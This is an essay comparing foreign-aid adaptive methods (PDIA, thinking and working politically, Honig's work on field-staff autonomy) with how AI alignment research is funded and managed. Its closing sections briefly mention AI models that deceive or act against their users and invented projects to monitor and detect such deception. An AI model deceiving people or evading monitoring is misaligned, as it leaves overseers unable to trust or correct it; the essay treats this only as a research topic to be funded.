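# Adaptive management and problem-driven iterative adaptation as models for research strategy

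## Where adaptive approaches came from and what they replace

Adaptive management means running a programme so that its actions also produce knowledge, which is used to change what is done next. Ecologists developed the idea in the 1970s for managing fisheries and other natural resources. Since the early 2010s, part of the foreign-aid sector has worked on the same principle, mainly through two methods. In problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), the people who own a problem break it down, try several small responses, reflect and try again. Thinking and working politically (TWP) means designing aid around who holds power over a change and what they want, and building coalitions to bring the change about. A network and a 2014 manifesto, both called "doing development differently" (DDD), joined these approaches into one movement.

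The movement for adaptive approaches in aid grew out of disappointment with plans that donors fixed years in advance. People who fund or lead research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and value, now face a similar problem because the systems and the companies that build them change faster than research plans do. Whether they can use the same approaches depends partly on which problems those approaches were meant to solve in aid.

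### The logframe

In most official aid, the plan is a logical framework, or logframe, which is a table, fixed at the start of a project, that links activities to outputs, outcomes and indicators. The logframe began at USAID, the US government's aid agency, which in 1969 asked a consulting firm to analyse its system for evaluating projects. According to Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), the consultants found that planners stated objectives too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a project had succeeded. Managers would not accept responsibility for benefits that depended on factors outside their control. Without clear targets, evaluators judged projects by their own ideas of good and bad, and their findings caused arguments.

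The consultants' remedy was a grid with four rows. From bottom to top, these are inputs (what a project spends and does), outputs, purpose and the wider goal. The four columns contain a description of each level, the indicators of success, the source of the data and the assumptions. Their worked example is a rice project, shown here without the columns for indicators and data sources.

| Level | What the plan contains | What else must hold for the next level to follow |
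|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Design a distribution system, build stores, recruit and train farmers, hire a credit specialist | Farmers are receptive to new methods; fertiliser prices stay stable |
| Outputs | A distribution system for fertiliser and high-yield seed, trained farmers, a credit system | Fertiliser goes where the need is; ten inches of rain fall between May and October |
| Purpose | Production rises | Prices stay stable; transport is adequate; storage exists |
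| Goal | Farm income rises | |

The table is a chain of if-then claims, read from bottom to top. If the farmers have seed, training and credit, and the rain comes, production should rise. The manager is accountable for producing the outputs, but only has to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose.

The logframe was originally designed to be less rigid than its reputation suggests. Practical Concepts Incorporated described every link in the chain as a hypothesis, and wanted evaluators to ask which plan was now the most realistic instead of looking for someone to blame. The tool became more rigid in use. INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015), a briefing from a British charity that trains aid organisations, reports that people often treat the logframe as a contract, so staff feel bound to carry out the activities as first written, and that evaluators may judge a project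 by indicators chosen before it began. The assumptions column, which some regard as the most important part, often gets the least serious attention. Practical Concepts had encouraged some of this rigidity by presenting the tool as a complement to contract law.

Suppose that in the second year of the rice project, the team learns that most of the farmers owe money to a local trader, who takes any extra harvest as repayment. Every output is on schedule and production may even rise, but farm income will not. It would make sense to cut back the training and work on the debts, but that work isn't in the table, and a manager whose next payment depends on the number of farmers trained will keep training them.

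The logframe can still be useful. Many people at INTRAC remember how much it improved projects whose staff had never thought through the link between activities and results. The briefing attributes much of the hostility toward the logframe to donors requiring it in so many circumstances that practitioners cannot choose when to use it.

### Isomorphic mimicry and capability traps

Matt Andrews and Lant Pritchett of Harvard and Michael Woolcock of the World Bank made a harsher complaint, about projects that aim to improve how a government works. Their 2012 paper, *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, begins with an education project in an African country that one of them had recently reviewed. It was the sixth in a series of large projects. The previous five, over twenty years, had all aimed to build both schools and the education ministry's ability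 to do its job. They had succeeded only in building schools, and the sixth was another request for money to build the ministry's capability.

They call this failure isomorphic mimicry, a term they adapted from the sociology of organisations. It means adopting the outward form of a good institution without its function. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) gives three cases. In 1996 researchers found 48 percent of teachers absent from government schools in the rural areas of the Indian states they surveyed. The Indian government responded in 2001 with a national programme of bigger budgets, better buildings, more hiring and more training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48 percent. Mozambique reformed its public finances so thoroughly that it outscored every African country except South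 Africa and Mauritius on a donor-defined assessment. Yet its laws and procedures on paper averaged a B and its practice a C, and ministry officials said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission's showcase was a modern jail and courthouse. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

This can go on for decades because an organisation can gain standing either by getting results or by resembling organisations that experts already approve of. Resemblance is quicker, and donors can verify it by checking, for example, whether a parliament has passed a procurement law. The minister who signs off on the law secures the next round of funding. Clerks and teachers follow the rules at best, and anyone who devises a local arrangement that works but looks odd gets no reward for it. Andrews and his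 co-authors call the result a capability trap, in which the government keeps reforming and receiving money but becomes no more capable. Donors often make the trap worse by giving a new organisation tasks far beyond its abilities, which discredits it before it has learned anything.

Pritchett and colleagues put ratings of state capability on a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, to show how slow progress has been. Myanmar became independent in 1948 and scored 2.5 on one of these ratings sixty years later. It had gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and at that pace would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the fifteen weakest countries, the average time needed across three such ratings is 672 years.

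These figures illustrate how slow progress has been, but they are not forecasts. They rest on subjective ratings, and a straight-line projection from South Korea's early decades would presumably have missed its rise. The larger gap in the argument is causal. Governments stagnated while receiving aid, but this does not show that aid projects held them back, and the authors drew their cases from places they knew well, with no comparison group. The Indian case is the most persuasive because the researchers measured the function itself, whether a teacher was in school, before and after the reform. Andrews and colleagues do credit conventional projects with great success at vaccination, roads and school building, where the solution is known and the difficulty is logistical.

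### Ecology and "muddling through"

The alternative has two older roots. In ecology, C. S. Holling and Carl Walters of the University of British Columbia developed adaptive management in the 1970s and 1980s, notably in a volume Holling edited in 1978 and Walters's 1986 textbook. They were addressing the problem that managers must act before they understand the system. A fishery manager, for example, has to set this year's catch without knowing how many fish the stock can lose. If the catch stays at the same moderate level every year, the data cluster around one point and don't answer that question. If the manager varies the catch and watches how the stock responds, some fish or income may be lost now, but later decisions improve. The manager therefore treats policy as an experiment, recording the predictions of rival models in advance and monitoring the results well enough to tell the models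 apart. Ecologists call the approach active if the manager acts partly in order to learn, and passive otherwise. The idea entered aid partly through conservation. From 1989, USAID funded a consortium of conservation organisations whose staff studied which strategies worked under which conditions.

The other source is a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". In the textbook method of the time, an official ranked all the relevant values, listed every option, traced the consequences of each and chose the best. Lindblom replied that nobody can do this for any complex question, and that competent officials do not try. In his account, they compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, and discover what they value by choosing among them. They take agreement between the interested parties as the sign of a good policy. They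 also expect to correct the policy later, and a small change is easy to reverse if it proves wrong.

Andrews and colleagues adopt this idea by name and add a political reason for it: cheap steps with early, visible success win over opponents of a reform and reveal hidden obstacles. They insist that muddling through need not mean being muddled, because the steps aim at one specific problem. This focus matters because small steps alone are not always enough. Yehezkel Dror, another policy scholar, objected in 1964 that they suffice only where present policy is broadly satisfactory and where both the problem and the means of addressing it stay much the same over time. A ministry in a capability trap does not meet the first condition, because its present policy is not satisfactory.

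The two traditions differ on what counts as learning. Ecologists wanted explicit models, controls and enough data for statistical power. Andrews and colleagues distinguish their kind of experimentation from a randomised trial, in which the intervention stays constant so that researchers can measure its effect. Their teams change the intervention as they go. This suits a team that needs a working answer soon, but it makes it harder to tell which changes made the difference.

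### PDIA, TWP and the manifesto

PDIA appeared in 2012 as four principles. Teams should start from problems that local people name, rather than from imported solutions. They need the people whose permission or support they depend on, called the authorising environment, to tolerate experiments. They should learn through quick feedback during the work, and involve everyone who must carry out the change, down to the front line. Andrews and colleagues presented PDIA as a synthesis of existing ideas and listed some sixteen forerunners. Harvard's Building State Capability programme has since taught the method through a toolkit and online courses.

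Thinking and working politically (TWP) came from donor agencies and the researchers around them. Donors had turned to governance after decades of poor results. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), this drew them into politics even though they tried to present governance as a technical subject. From the early 2000s, the UK's Department for International Development (DFID) funded long research programmes on how power works in the countries it aided. In 2013, senior British officials and scholars formed a TWP network to move from analysing politics to acting on that analysis. Roll (2021), in *Institutional Change through Development Assistance*, sets out TWP's three principles: analyse power and interests before choosing an aim, work through local people who have influence, and keep the goal firm while staying flexible about how to reach it.

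In October 2014 the PDIA team and researchers from ODI, a London think tank, brought practitioners together at Harvard. By the account in ODI's *Doing development differently*, participants came to share examples of successful programmes and identify common principles, and the manifesto followed. As ODI published it, it attributes six habits to successful initiatives:

- They solve local problems that local people define and keep redefining.
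- They have real support at political, managerial and social levels.
- They work through local conveners who bring together everyone with a stake.
- They merge design with implementation in rapid cycles of planning, action, reflection and revision.
- They make small bets, pursuing what shows promise and dropping the rest.
- They produce real results that build trust and last.

Signatories pledge to apply these principles in their own work, document what they try, spell out the practical implications and encourage others to join, but the pledge sets no target, deadline or duty to report failures. Another weakness is that the participants drew the principles from successful programmes, so they would not have learned whether failed ones also had local conveners and rapid cycles.

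Proponents of both PDIA and TWP are suspicious of ready-made solutions, but the two approaches are quite different in daily use. The table follows Roll's comparison.

| | PDIA | TWP |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Local officials, with visiting facilitators | Staff of an aid programme, usually in a permanent local office |
| How formal the process is | A toolkit gives defined steps and tools | Three broad principles, which each team applies in its own way |
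| How change should come about | Officials devise their own solution and gain skill by doing so | Reformers build coalitions, with the programme's support |
| How it handles politics | Facilitators attend to the authorising environment and leave political work to local people | Staff analyse power openly and act on what they find |
| Scale and cost | Small to medium; repeated short visits | Medium to large; usually millions of dollars over three to five years |
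| Partners | Governments, so far | Governments and others |

PDIA therefore depends heavily on the officials who take part. If they do not want the problem solved, or lack the standing to get permission, the facilitators have little else to work with. A TWP team can look for other allies, but it has no agreed procedure, so a funder has trouble telling whether the team is patiently building a coalition or is busy without making progress.

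The two communities overlapped from the start and partly merged. The TWP network secured funding and a secretariat at the University of Birmingham in 2016, and Roll reports that many DDD members then moved to it. DFID adopted the ideas most widely, and Australia's aid agency and the Asia Foundation also tried them. Green (2016), in *Where has the Doing Development Differently movement got to, two years on?*, found many pilots and case studies but raised two concerns. Promising examples, usually the work of a maverick working unnoticed, rarely spread, and parts of the movement relied on money from the official donors whose procedures it wanted to change.

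### After the closure of USAID

The second worry proved well founded. In early 2025 the Trump administration paused US foreign aid, then ended about 83 percent of USAID's awards and dismissed nearly all of its 10,000 staff. Kenny and Collinson (2026) report in *U.S. Foreign Assistance* that as many as 280,000 contract workers also lost their jobs. In *Shaken but Not Deterred*, Coggio dates the agency's abolition to July 2025, though a legal shell survives. US foreign aid fell by more than $24 billion in fiscal 2025, to $47.3 billion. DeSilver (2026) calculates in *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* that this was the lowest figure in over two decades after inflation.

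Other donors cut aid as well. The OECD (2026) reported in April that official development assistance from its member donors fell 23.1 percent in real terms in calendar year 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the decline, and IISD's *ODA in historic decline latest OECD data* attributes nearly all of it to the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan and France together. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites projections of a further 6.9 percent fall in 2026.

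When USAID closed, the adaptive movement lost knowledge as well as money. Staff had built their own collection of TWP material, under the milder name "Context-Driven Adaptation", and the agency had written learning and adapting into its programme rules. A USAID review from before the closure described TWP as "neither a silver bullet nor a passing fad". It also found that flexibility sometimes shrank over a programme's life, in one case apparently because the donor paid by results. That kind of knowledge was held in offices that no longer exist. Former staff are trying to save some of it. For example, *A reflection on TWP at USAID* (Jacobstein, 2025) announced a paper on how the agenda had advanced inside the agency.

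American aid continues under the State Department, which absorbed what was left of USAID. Congress had agreed on about $50 billion for foreign assistance by early 2026, according to Devex's *What comes next for US foreign assistance?* (2026). Kenny and Collinson describe the result as an aid programme without an aid agency. The TWP network also survives. *TWP CoP September-October 2025 Newsletter* (Mujuru, 2025) listed new guidance on doing political analysis quickly from the British foreign ministry, which took over DFID in 2020, and a diagnostic tool that British officials had developed with the network. *Next PEA course Feb-June 2026* (Piron, 2025) advertised a 17-week training course by ODI and The Policy Practice, a consultancy. Such guidance and courses are evidence that people still want to learn the methods, but only weak evidence that anyone is still running adaptive programmes on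 the former scale.

The closure shows that a team can adapt to its village, its ministry and its budget and still be shut down by a decision made far above the people whose support it had cultivated. It doesn't show whether the methods work, since nothing suggests that the administration chose which programmes to close by how their managers ran them. PDIA's small visiting teams may be cheaper to maintain than TWP's permanent offices, but a PDIA exercise is usually part of a larger programme and ends when that programme does.

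### Alignment research and the people who pay for it

Alignment research is much younger and far smaller than foreign aid. It divides into research agendas, each with its own problem, methods and theory of change (a stated account of how the work should lead to its goal and what that depends on). Some researchers try to interpret the computations inside a model. Others look for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for a person to check, build safeguards meant to work even if a model acts against its users, or test models for deception and dangerous abilities.

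The leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, fund their own alignment teams. Alignment work also happens in universities, in nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and in government bodies, of which the UK's AI Security Institute is the best known. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the UK institute also make grants.

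Most of these people cannot put their own results into practice. A better method for catching a deceptive model protects nobody until a developer uses it in training or deployment, or a government requires it. An outside group may not be able to test the method properly without the developer's help, because the strongest models run on company servers. Aid workers will recognise this arrangement, in which one party has the money, another has the idea, and a third, with its own deadlines and rivals, decides whether anything changes. Mimicry is possible here too, since a company can publish an impressive safety policy without changing what its engineers do.

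Conditions also change faster in alignment research than in a ministry. Dror's conditions for small steps included a stable problem and stable means, and alignment research has neither. Developers replace their models within months, company policies and staff turn over, and forecasts of when AI will reach a given level have shifted. Suppose a grant made in December 2024 funds two years of work on software that reads a chatbot's written reasoning and flags signs of deception. The grantee delivers the software on time, and it performs well on the models of 2024. By December 2026, the developer it was meant for has moved to agents that work for hours at a time and write down less of their reasoning. In logframe terms, the grantee has produced every output, but an assumption that nobody thought to write in the last column has failed.

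## Deciding whether to work adaptively, and what the evidence says

A grant that let its holder change course might have kept the monitoring software useful when the models of 2026 replaced those of 2024. But flexibility requires staff to spend hours on reviews, and the funder gives up the fixed standard by which it would have judged the result. A fixed plan is better for some jobs, and a manager has to work out which ones before choosing among PDIA, TWP and other approaches.

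### Roll's three questions

Roll treats PDIA and TWP as one family and argues that whether they are likely to beat conventional planning depends on three features of the work: complexity, contentiousness and predictability. Complexity depends mostly on whether a standard solution exists. Roads and vaccination programmes usually score low, while reforming how a government manages its money scores high because officials have to change how they work and who is responsible for what. Contentiousness is the likelihood that politicians or organised groups will fight over the problem or the remedy, and it can rise before an election. Predictability is low where personal networks count for more than formal rules, or where the state is fragile.

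The features form a decision tree. Roll recommends an adaptive approach if the problem is complex, if the context is unpredictable, or if people will fight over the work. Otherwise, Roll recommends a conventional plan.

A project can be more complex than it looks. Building a road becomes complicated when it requires evicting people who distrust the government, and a remote school that seems to need a builder may have a different problem, such as a budget that never arrives. Roll therefore wants planners to investigate how complex a project is before they assume an answer. Roll also notes that donors can make a country less predictable, because many small, uncoordinated projects weaken the government that has to deal with them.

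The tree's three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and it recommends an adaptive approach for seven of them. Roll accepts this and concludes that adaptive approaches suit most development projects. That makes the tree a weak filter. It also sets no threshold for calling a problem complex, so a manager who already wants flexibility will nearly always find a reason for it. It leaves out whether the team has the time and skill to work this way. The tree is probably more useful for parts of a programme than for the whole, because a complex reform usually has some parts that suit a fixed plan.

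### How much freedom to give field staff

The largest dataset comes from Dan Honig's 2018 book *Navigation by Judgment*, which studies how much freedom aid agencies give their field staff, a narrower subject than PDIA or TWP. Honig uses the title for a style of management in which field staff may revise even a project's strategy. As he explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he built a database of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 180 countries over 40 years, and added eight case studies of American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa.

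The argument starts from the knowledge that an officer in the field can gain but a manager in Washington cannot check. Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, gives the hypothetical case of a training scheme run with a youth ministry whose minister is about to lose his job. A well-informed officer would start bringing career civil servants onto the steering committee before the successor arrives. An officer who has to justify every step with hard evidence can't do that, and has little reason to keep collecting the kind of information that would have made it possible.

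Giving staff freedom to use their judgment also has drawbacks. They may serve their own interests or those of the people they work among, and well-meaning staff can be wrong. Staff also treat similar cases differently, which matters when the job is to follow a procedure exactly. Green (2018), in *Book Review*, quotes Honig's description of judgment as "a second-best strategy", to be used where it does less damage than control from headquarters.

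To test the argument, Honig measured each donor's autonomy using surveys that monitored the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement between donors and recipient governments on making aid more effective. Five indicators, such as whether a donor used the recipient's own procurement system and whether it tied its aid to purchases from its own country, give each donor a score between 0 and 1. DFID scored 0.80, ranking second among 33 agencies, and USAID scored 0.36, ranking thirtieth. This is an indirect measure of how headquarters treats its field staff, but the scores correlated at 0.73 with a small survey in which he asked aid experts about autonomy directly.

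The published analysis covers over 9,000 projects that ended up with a success rating on a six-point scale, from 1994 to 2013. In simplified form the model is:

success = β₁ × unpredictability + β₂ × (unpredictability × autonomy) + controls + fixed effects

Unpredictability is the recipient country's score on the State Fragility Index, which rises as a state becomes less stable. The fixed effects subtract each donor's average rating, so the model compares each donor's projects only with one another. A negative β₁ means projects do worse in fragile states, and a positive β₂ means autonomy reduces this effect.

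For the least autonomous donor, Honig's model predicts a rating more than half a point lower in a country as fragile as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia. For the most autonomous donor, the gap is about 0.06 points. Autonomy therefore removed most of the drop in ratings associated with fragility, though it did not make fragile countries easier to work in than stable ones. The model cannot show which donor did better in Nigeria, because agencies may rate the same performance differently.

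The benefit also depends on the task. In an earlier working paper, also called *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2014) found it mainly in work whose results are hard to measure, such as building an organisation's capacity, rather than in work like road construction. He calls how measurable the results are "verifiability". The International Growth Centre's *Choices, choices* quotes him as defining it by how closely the best available number tracks the project's goal.

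Two projects in South Africa illustrate the difference. In the mid-2000s, both USAID and DFID wanted municipal governments to run their finances and services better. USAID sent trainers to hold sessions on set topics and counted attendance. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. The USAID project met its targets but changed little. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, one long-serving manager did not remember USAID at all, although it had given the municipality both training and an adviser. The DFID project had only modest success, but it changed some municipal practices, and the national government used it as a model for its own programme.

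The result was reversed for two projects in South Africa to stop mothers passing HIV to their children. According to Roll, USAID's close control did much better than DFID's looser management. Counting the patients who receive the drugs comes close to measuring the goal itself, and the country was a fairly predictable place to work. This was the only pair of cases in the book where discretion looked like a handicap.

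The success ratings are the obvious weak point because they come from the agencies' own evaluations, as the Development Policy Centre (2018) noted in a piece on the book. The average is 4.3 out of 6, and Honig thinks it highly likely that ratings run too high. A constant upward bias would not affect his result, because the fixed effects remove it. But if staff with more freedom also rated their own work more generously in fragile states, that alone could produce the pattern he found. He controlled for whether project staff, the agency's own evaluation unit or an outside contractor did the evaluation, and the result held. He also checked whether the freer agencies were choosing easier countries and sectors, and found no sign of it.

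A harder problem is that all the variation in autonomy comes from only nine donors. Agencies that trust their staff may also hire better staff, and nine donors are too few to separate the effects of autonomy and hiring. The full title of the International Growth Centre piece raises the question of whether donors should give employees more autonomy "or simply choose them better". In practice a funder would want to do both, and Honig argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that organisations which rely on judgment should put more effort into selecting and training people.

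Evidence from Nigeria avoids the problem of self-rating. Rasul and Rogger (2013), a working paper published in final form in 2018, matched 4,700 government projects to the 63 civil service organisations responsible for them. It combined independent engineering assessments of each project's completion and quality with a survey of management practices in each organisation. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy finished more of the work and did it better. This is still a correlation, since managers may give more freedom to officials who have earned it. The finding also fits awkwardly with the idea that autonomy matters mainly when results are hard to verify, because an engineer could verify these. Nigeria's government may be unpredictable enough for judgment to matter even on simple work, as Roll's tree would suggest, but that is a guess.

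### Tests of PDIA

Freedom for staff is only one ingredient of PDIA. A team can have plenty of it and never break a problem down or hold a review, so PDIA has to be evaluated separately, and at first there was almost no evidence on it. In 2014, DFID asked whether problem-driven, iterative reform leads to wider improvements in government. Rao (2014), in *Problem-driven iterative approaches and wider governance reform*, found no conclusive evidence either way, because nobody had yet evaluated the projects that used the method explicitly.

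Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, who invented problem-driven iterative adaptation, compared health-sector reforms in *Doing Iterative and Adaptive Work* (2016). They report that more successful reforms averaged 2.72 on a flexibility scale from 0 to 4, while less successful ones averaged 1.06. A project scored well if it continually assessed its progress, got constant feedback on how well it was dealing with the main problems, had chances to adjust its content, and used the resulting ideas while it was still running.

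The gap is large, but causation could run in either direction. A project that is going well earns the trust to change its plans, while one in trouble tends to attract closer supervision. Researchers scoring past projects also find it hard to ignore how each one ended, and these researchers advocated the approach they were scoring.

Lawson and Harris (2023) come closer to a field test in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea for public financial management reform?* They followed a programme that CABRI, an intergovernmental network of African finance ministries, developed with the Harvard team. In 2018 six countries each put forward a team of six mid-level or senior officials. Each team chose a problem in its government's financial management and found a senior official to endorse the work. The teams had about eight months to work on their problems alongside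 their ordinary jobs, supported by an online course, two workshops and visits from coaches, and three of the six made progress.

| Country | Problem the team chose | Position in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Ministries failed to spend their investment budgets | New procurement protocol; guidelines and a budget line for feasibility studies; spending up sharply |
| Lesotho | The finance ministry did not know how much cash other ministries needed, or when | Cash monitoring unit; monthly reconciliation of accounts; many bank accounts closed |
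| Liberia | Too little money for public investment, and some of it unspent | Task force on the wage bill; stated policy of raising investment |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Spending did not produce the intended results | Some training and project reviews, but no discernible progress on the problem |
| Ghana | Ministries overspent their budgets | Training, and a proposal to list unpaid bills, but no discernible progress |
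| Nigeria | Too little money for primary health care | No room in the budget after a recession |

The Central African result is the most impressive. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of its domestically financed investment budget that the government spent rose from 1 to 56 percent in health and from 17 to 40 percent in education. Money reaching clinics and schools is a change in function, which isomorphic mimicry does not produce. But the figures start the year before the programme did, and Lawson and Harris had no comparison group and did not try to estimate a causal effect. They also considered this problem slightly less complex than the other five, since ministries generally want to spend their budgets.

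Liberia's progress is less substantial. A task force and a policy statement are easy to produce, and the worsening economy and the IMF's suspension of its lending programme had already given the government a strong reason to cut running costs and protect investment.

Politics was the main obstacle for the three stalled teams. Ghana's team wanted tighter spending controls and considered naming the ministries that broke the existing ones. It then discovered that senior people in government had approved many of the breaches. The team in Côte d'Ivoire spent most of its eight months analysing the problem and concluded that part of it was a lack of discipline, which it could do little about. The Nigerian team's sponsor, the director-general of the budget, was willing to help but could not win enough support from his superiors to get the team the meetings or data it needed. The team also found it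 increasingly hard to meet from September, when its members had to prepare the next year's budget.

By contrast, two senior officials in the Central African Republic took an active part and won the support of other decision-makers. The country had the worst governance ratings of the six but got the best result, so a difficult setting did not rule out success where the team had strong backing. Lawson and Harris suspect that the more political problems needed more than eight months and one small team, and they mention a larger PDIA effort in Sri Lanka with five teams.

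Several features of the evaluation could make the method look better than it is. The researchers visited the Central African Republic, Lesotho and Liberia, the same three countries where they found progress. They acknowledge that a team's level of organisation affected which countries they visited and may have biased their findings. Of the 36 participants, 30 answered a survey at the start and 24 at the end. The drop was entirely in Lesotho and Nigeria, and only one of Ghana's six officials answered either time. In the second survey, between 71 and 91 percent reported a significant improvement in each of five skills, but participants who had lost interest were presumably the most likely to skip it. The Gates Foundation paid for the evaluation and the inventors of PDIA did not write it, which is an advantage over earlier work. However, staff of the network that ran the programme helped to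 collect the data.

Lawson and Harris summarise five objections to PDIA that Allen raised on the IMF's public finance blog in 2017. Allen argued that PDIA's published successes do not represent most developing countries, that the line between a problem and its solution is often unclear, that important terms are ambiguous, that the method demands a lot of local officials' time, and that it may be a technical response to problems that are basically political. The results from the six ministries largely support the last two objections. The teams that could not meet every week were the ones that stalled, and technical fixes did little to reduce Ghana's overspending.

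The complaint about ambiguous terms matters because it affects how PDIA's successes are counted. Rao mentions an analysis which found that most successful institutional reforms had followed PDIA's principles, often without acknowledging them. If a reform can count as PDIA when nobody involved had heard of it, advocates can claim almost any success after the fact. A programme that commits to the method in advance, as CABRI's did, is a fairer test, and three out of six cases there made progress, on a generous definition.

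The Lesotho case also shows where a fixed plan can take over from PDIA. Governments often aim in the long term to bring all their cash balances into one treasury account. Lawson and Harris think that a PDIA team could well identify this as the next step, but that many countries would then need ordinary technical assistance to install the computer systems and write the legal framework.

### The dispute over TWP

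Evidence on TWP consists mostly of case studies. One of the stronger ones, by David Booth in 2014, compares two attempts to reform land rights in the Philippines. In Roll's account, the World Bank, the Australian aid agency and the Philippine government spent millions of dollars and several years on a pre-planned project that failed to reach its goals. The Asia Foundation then ran a much cheaper project with USAID money. Its local team knew the informal networks around the issue and expected many of its attempts to fail, so it split in two and tried different strategies. One strategy led to a new law, and the number of residential land titles granted rose tenfold the following year. The second project benefited from coming after the first, and one pair of projects proves little about TWP in general. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that reform would have happened anyway.

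Comparisons like Booth's are rare. In 2019 Dasandi, Laws, Marquette and Robinson reviewed 44 case studies of TWP, and *What does the evidence tell us about 'thinking and working politically'* (Green 2019) sets out their findings. Programme insiders had written most of the studies. Only one discussed what might have happened without the programme, and very few described anything that went wrong. Only seven of the programmes worked exclusively in countries on the World Bank's list of fragile situations, although discretion seems to matter most in such places, judging by Honig's figures. The cases were also so alike that the reviewers could not tell whether practitioners were reaching a real consensus or falling into groupthink.

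Marquette also worried that TWP programmes could do harm. They hire politically connected staff who can direct money, and in Green's post she points out that the programmes are experiments without the usual safeguards. Yet the same review, as Roll quotes it, concluded that TWP's main value may lie in preventing the damage aid does when it ignores politics. That is plausible but unusually hard to check, because a harmful project that nobody started has no results to measure.

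Green thought the review was too narrow because it left out the PDIA team's work and an independent academic's detailed study of the Asia Foundation's programme in the Philippines. He asked what kind of evidence would satisfy the reviewers. Dasandi replied that authors could compare their programme with similar ones that had not used TWP, and could check their interviews against other kinds of data. This is a modest standard, and Booth's comparison largely meets the first part.

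Tom Aston, who used to work at ODI, has written the fullest defence of the approach, *(Re)making the case for adaptive management* (Aston 2022). He concedes that it spread because of committed individuals inside donor agencies, not because of the evidence, but argues that there is now evidence to support it. A library at ODI lists 112 documents on adaptive programmes from 2006 to 2022. Aston says it was fair in 2016 to charge that authors picked their own successes, but that this is less fair now because the studies have improved. He considers randomised trials of adaptive programmes both practically impossible and unsuitable, and thinks case-based methods can establish causes well enough.

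He also points to three studies that followed programmes over many years. One is a 2021 review by Piron and four colleagues of twenty years of British governance programmes in Nigeria, which Aston cites as evidence that adaptive management can have effects over the medium term. Reforms can take a decade or more to show results, so a long study can catch effects that eight-month evaluations miss. But the review offers no comparison, and much else happened in Nigeria over that period that could also explain the results. The review is also not entirely independent, since Aston names Piron among the early champions of adaptive work at DFID. Insiders can still be critical of the method, though, as Marquette is on the same list and co-wrote the harshest review.

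Aston acknowledges that too many of the publications are ones that DFID and its successor commissioned about themselves, that too many came from ODI, and that "far too much" of the evidence is about Nigeria. He wants more accounts of adaptive programmes that failed. He is also right that trials fit such programmes badly, and a careful case study can show how one event led to another. But the 112 documents should not be counted as separate tests, and writing better accounts of the chosen cases does not show what happened in the others. A donor could deal with much of this without a trial by listing all its adaptive programmes when they start and reporting on every one.

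The evidence supports a narrower claim than the movement usually makes. There is fairly good reason to give wide discretion to the people closest to the work when conditions are unpredictable and results are hard to measure, but much less evidence that PDIA's steps or TWP's principles improve on discretion alone.

### Sorting alignment work

Roll's three questions apply to alignment research with some adjustment, and Honig's question about verifiability is worth adding. The four projects in this table are invented.

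| Invented project | Complex? | Contentious? | Predictable? | Does a count track the goal? | Way of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a set of tests for dangerous abilities to an agreed specification in four months | No | No | Yes, for four months | Mostly | Fixed plan |
| Find a way to detect deception in models that write down little of their reasoning | Yes | Not very | No | Partly | Short cycles of trying and revising |
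| Get a developer to use a monitoring tool that already works | No, technically | Yes | No | Yes, at the end | Coalition-building, as in TWP |
| Work out what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction reliably | Yes | No | Fairly | No | Wide discretion, with occasional expert review |

The test suite belongs with roads and vaccines because its builders know what to make, and the funder can check the tests against the specification as they arrive. A plan with dates and deliverables will work better than a fortnightly discussion of whether the problem is the right one. This holds only because the project is short. If it ran for two years, developers would replace the models it was meant to test, and the project would fall on the unpredictable branch of Roll's tree. The earlier decision about which abilities to test is also much more complex than building the tests.

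Detecting deception is closer to the problems Andrews and his co-authors designed PDIA for. Nobody has a standard solution, and each attempt on a real model should teach researchers something about how to make the next attempt. The funder could fix the goal and let the researchers choose the method. The percentage of deceptive answers caught is useful to the team, but if payment depends on it, researchers have a reason to choose kinds of deception that are easy to catch.

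The monitoring tool looks simple because it works. The difficulty is inside the company developing the product, where engineers may object that the tool slows the product down and managers may not want to know what it finds. More technical milestones would not help, just as more training did not help Ghana's officials when their superiors had approved the overspending. The team needs someone inside the company with both the will and the standing to act, because will alone was not enough for Nigeria's budget director.

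Roll's scheme does not handle the theoretical question well. The question is complex, so the tree leads to an adaptive approach, but PDIA's rapid cycles depend on action that quickly produces feedback, and a theorist may work for months with nothing to show. Frequent check-ins would encourage small publishable results, which are as poor a measure of progress as attendance at a training session. Honig's findings suggest it would be better to choose the researcher carefully, allow a lot of freedom, and occasionally ask other experts whether the reasoning is sound.

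The comparison with aid is weak in several ways. Honig's results come largely from differences in how closely politicians control aid agencies, and a private foundation doesn't answer to a legislature. If a foundation already lets researchers do mostly what they like, loosening control further may not help, and some of its grants may need firmer management. The UK's AI Security Institute is more like the agencies Honig studied because it is a government body.

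Discretion worked in aid because the officer in the field knew things that headquarters did not. In alignment, much of the equivalent knowledge belongs to employees of the AI companies, who know which tools their colleagues would accept and what the next model will be like. An outside researcher with a grant may know little more about this than the funder does, in which case letting the researcher decide adds little information. Honig also measured unpredictability by the fragility of states, so his data do not show whether discretion helps as much when the unpredictability comes from rapid technical progress.

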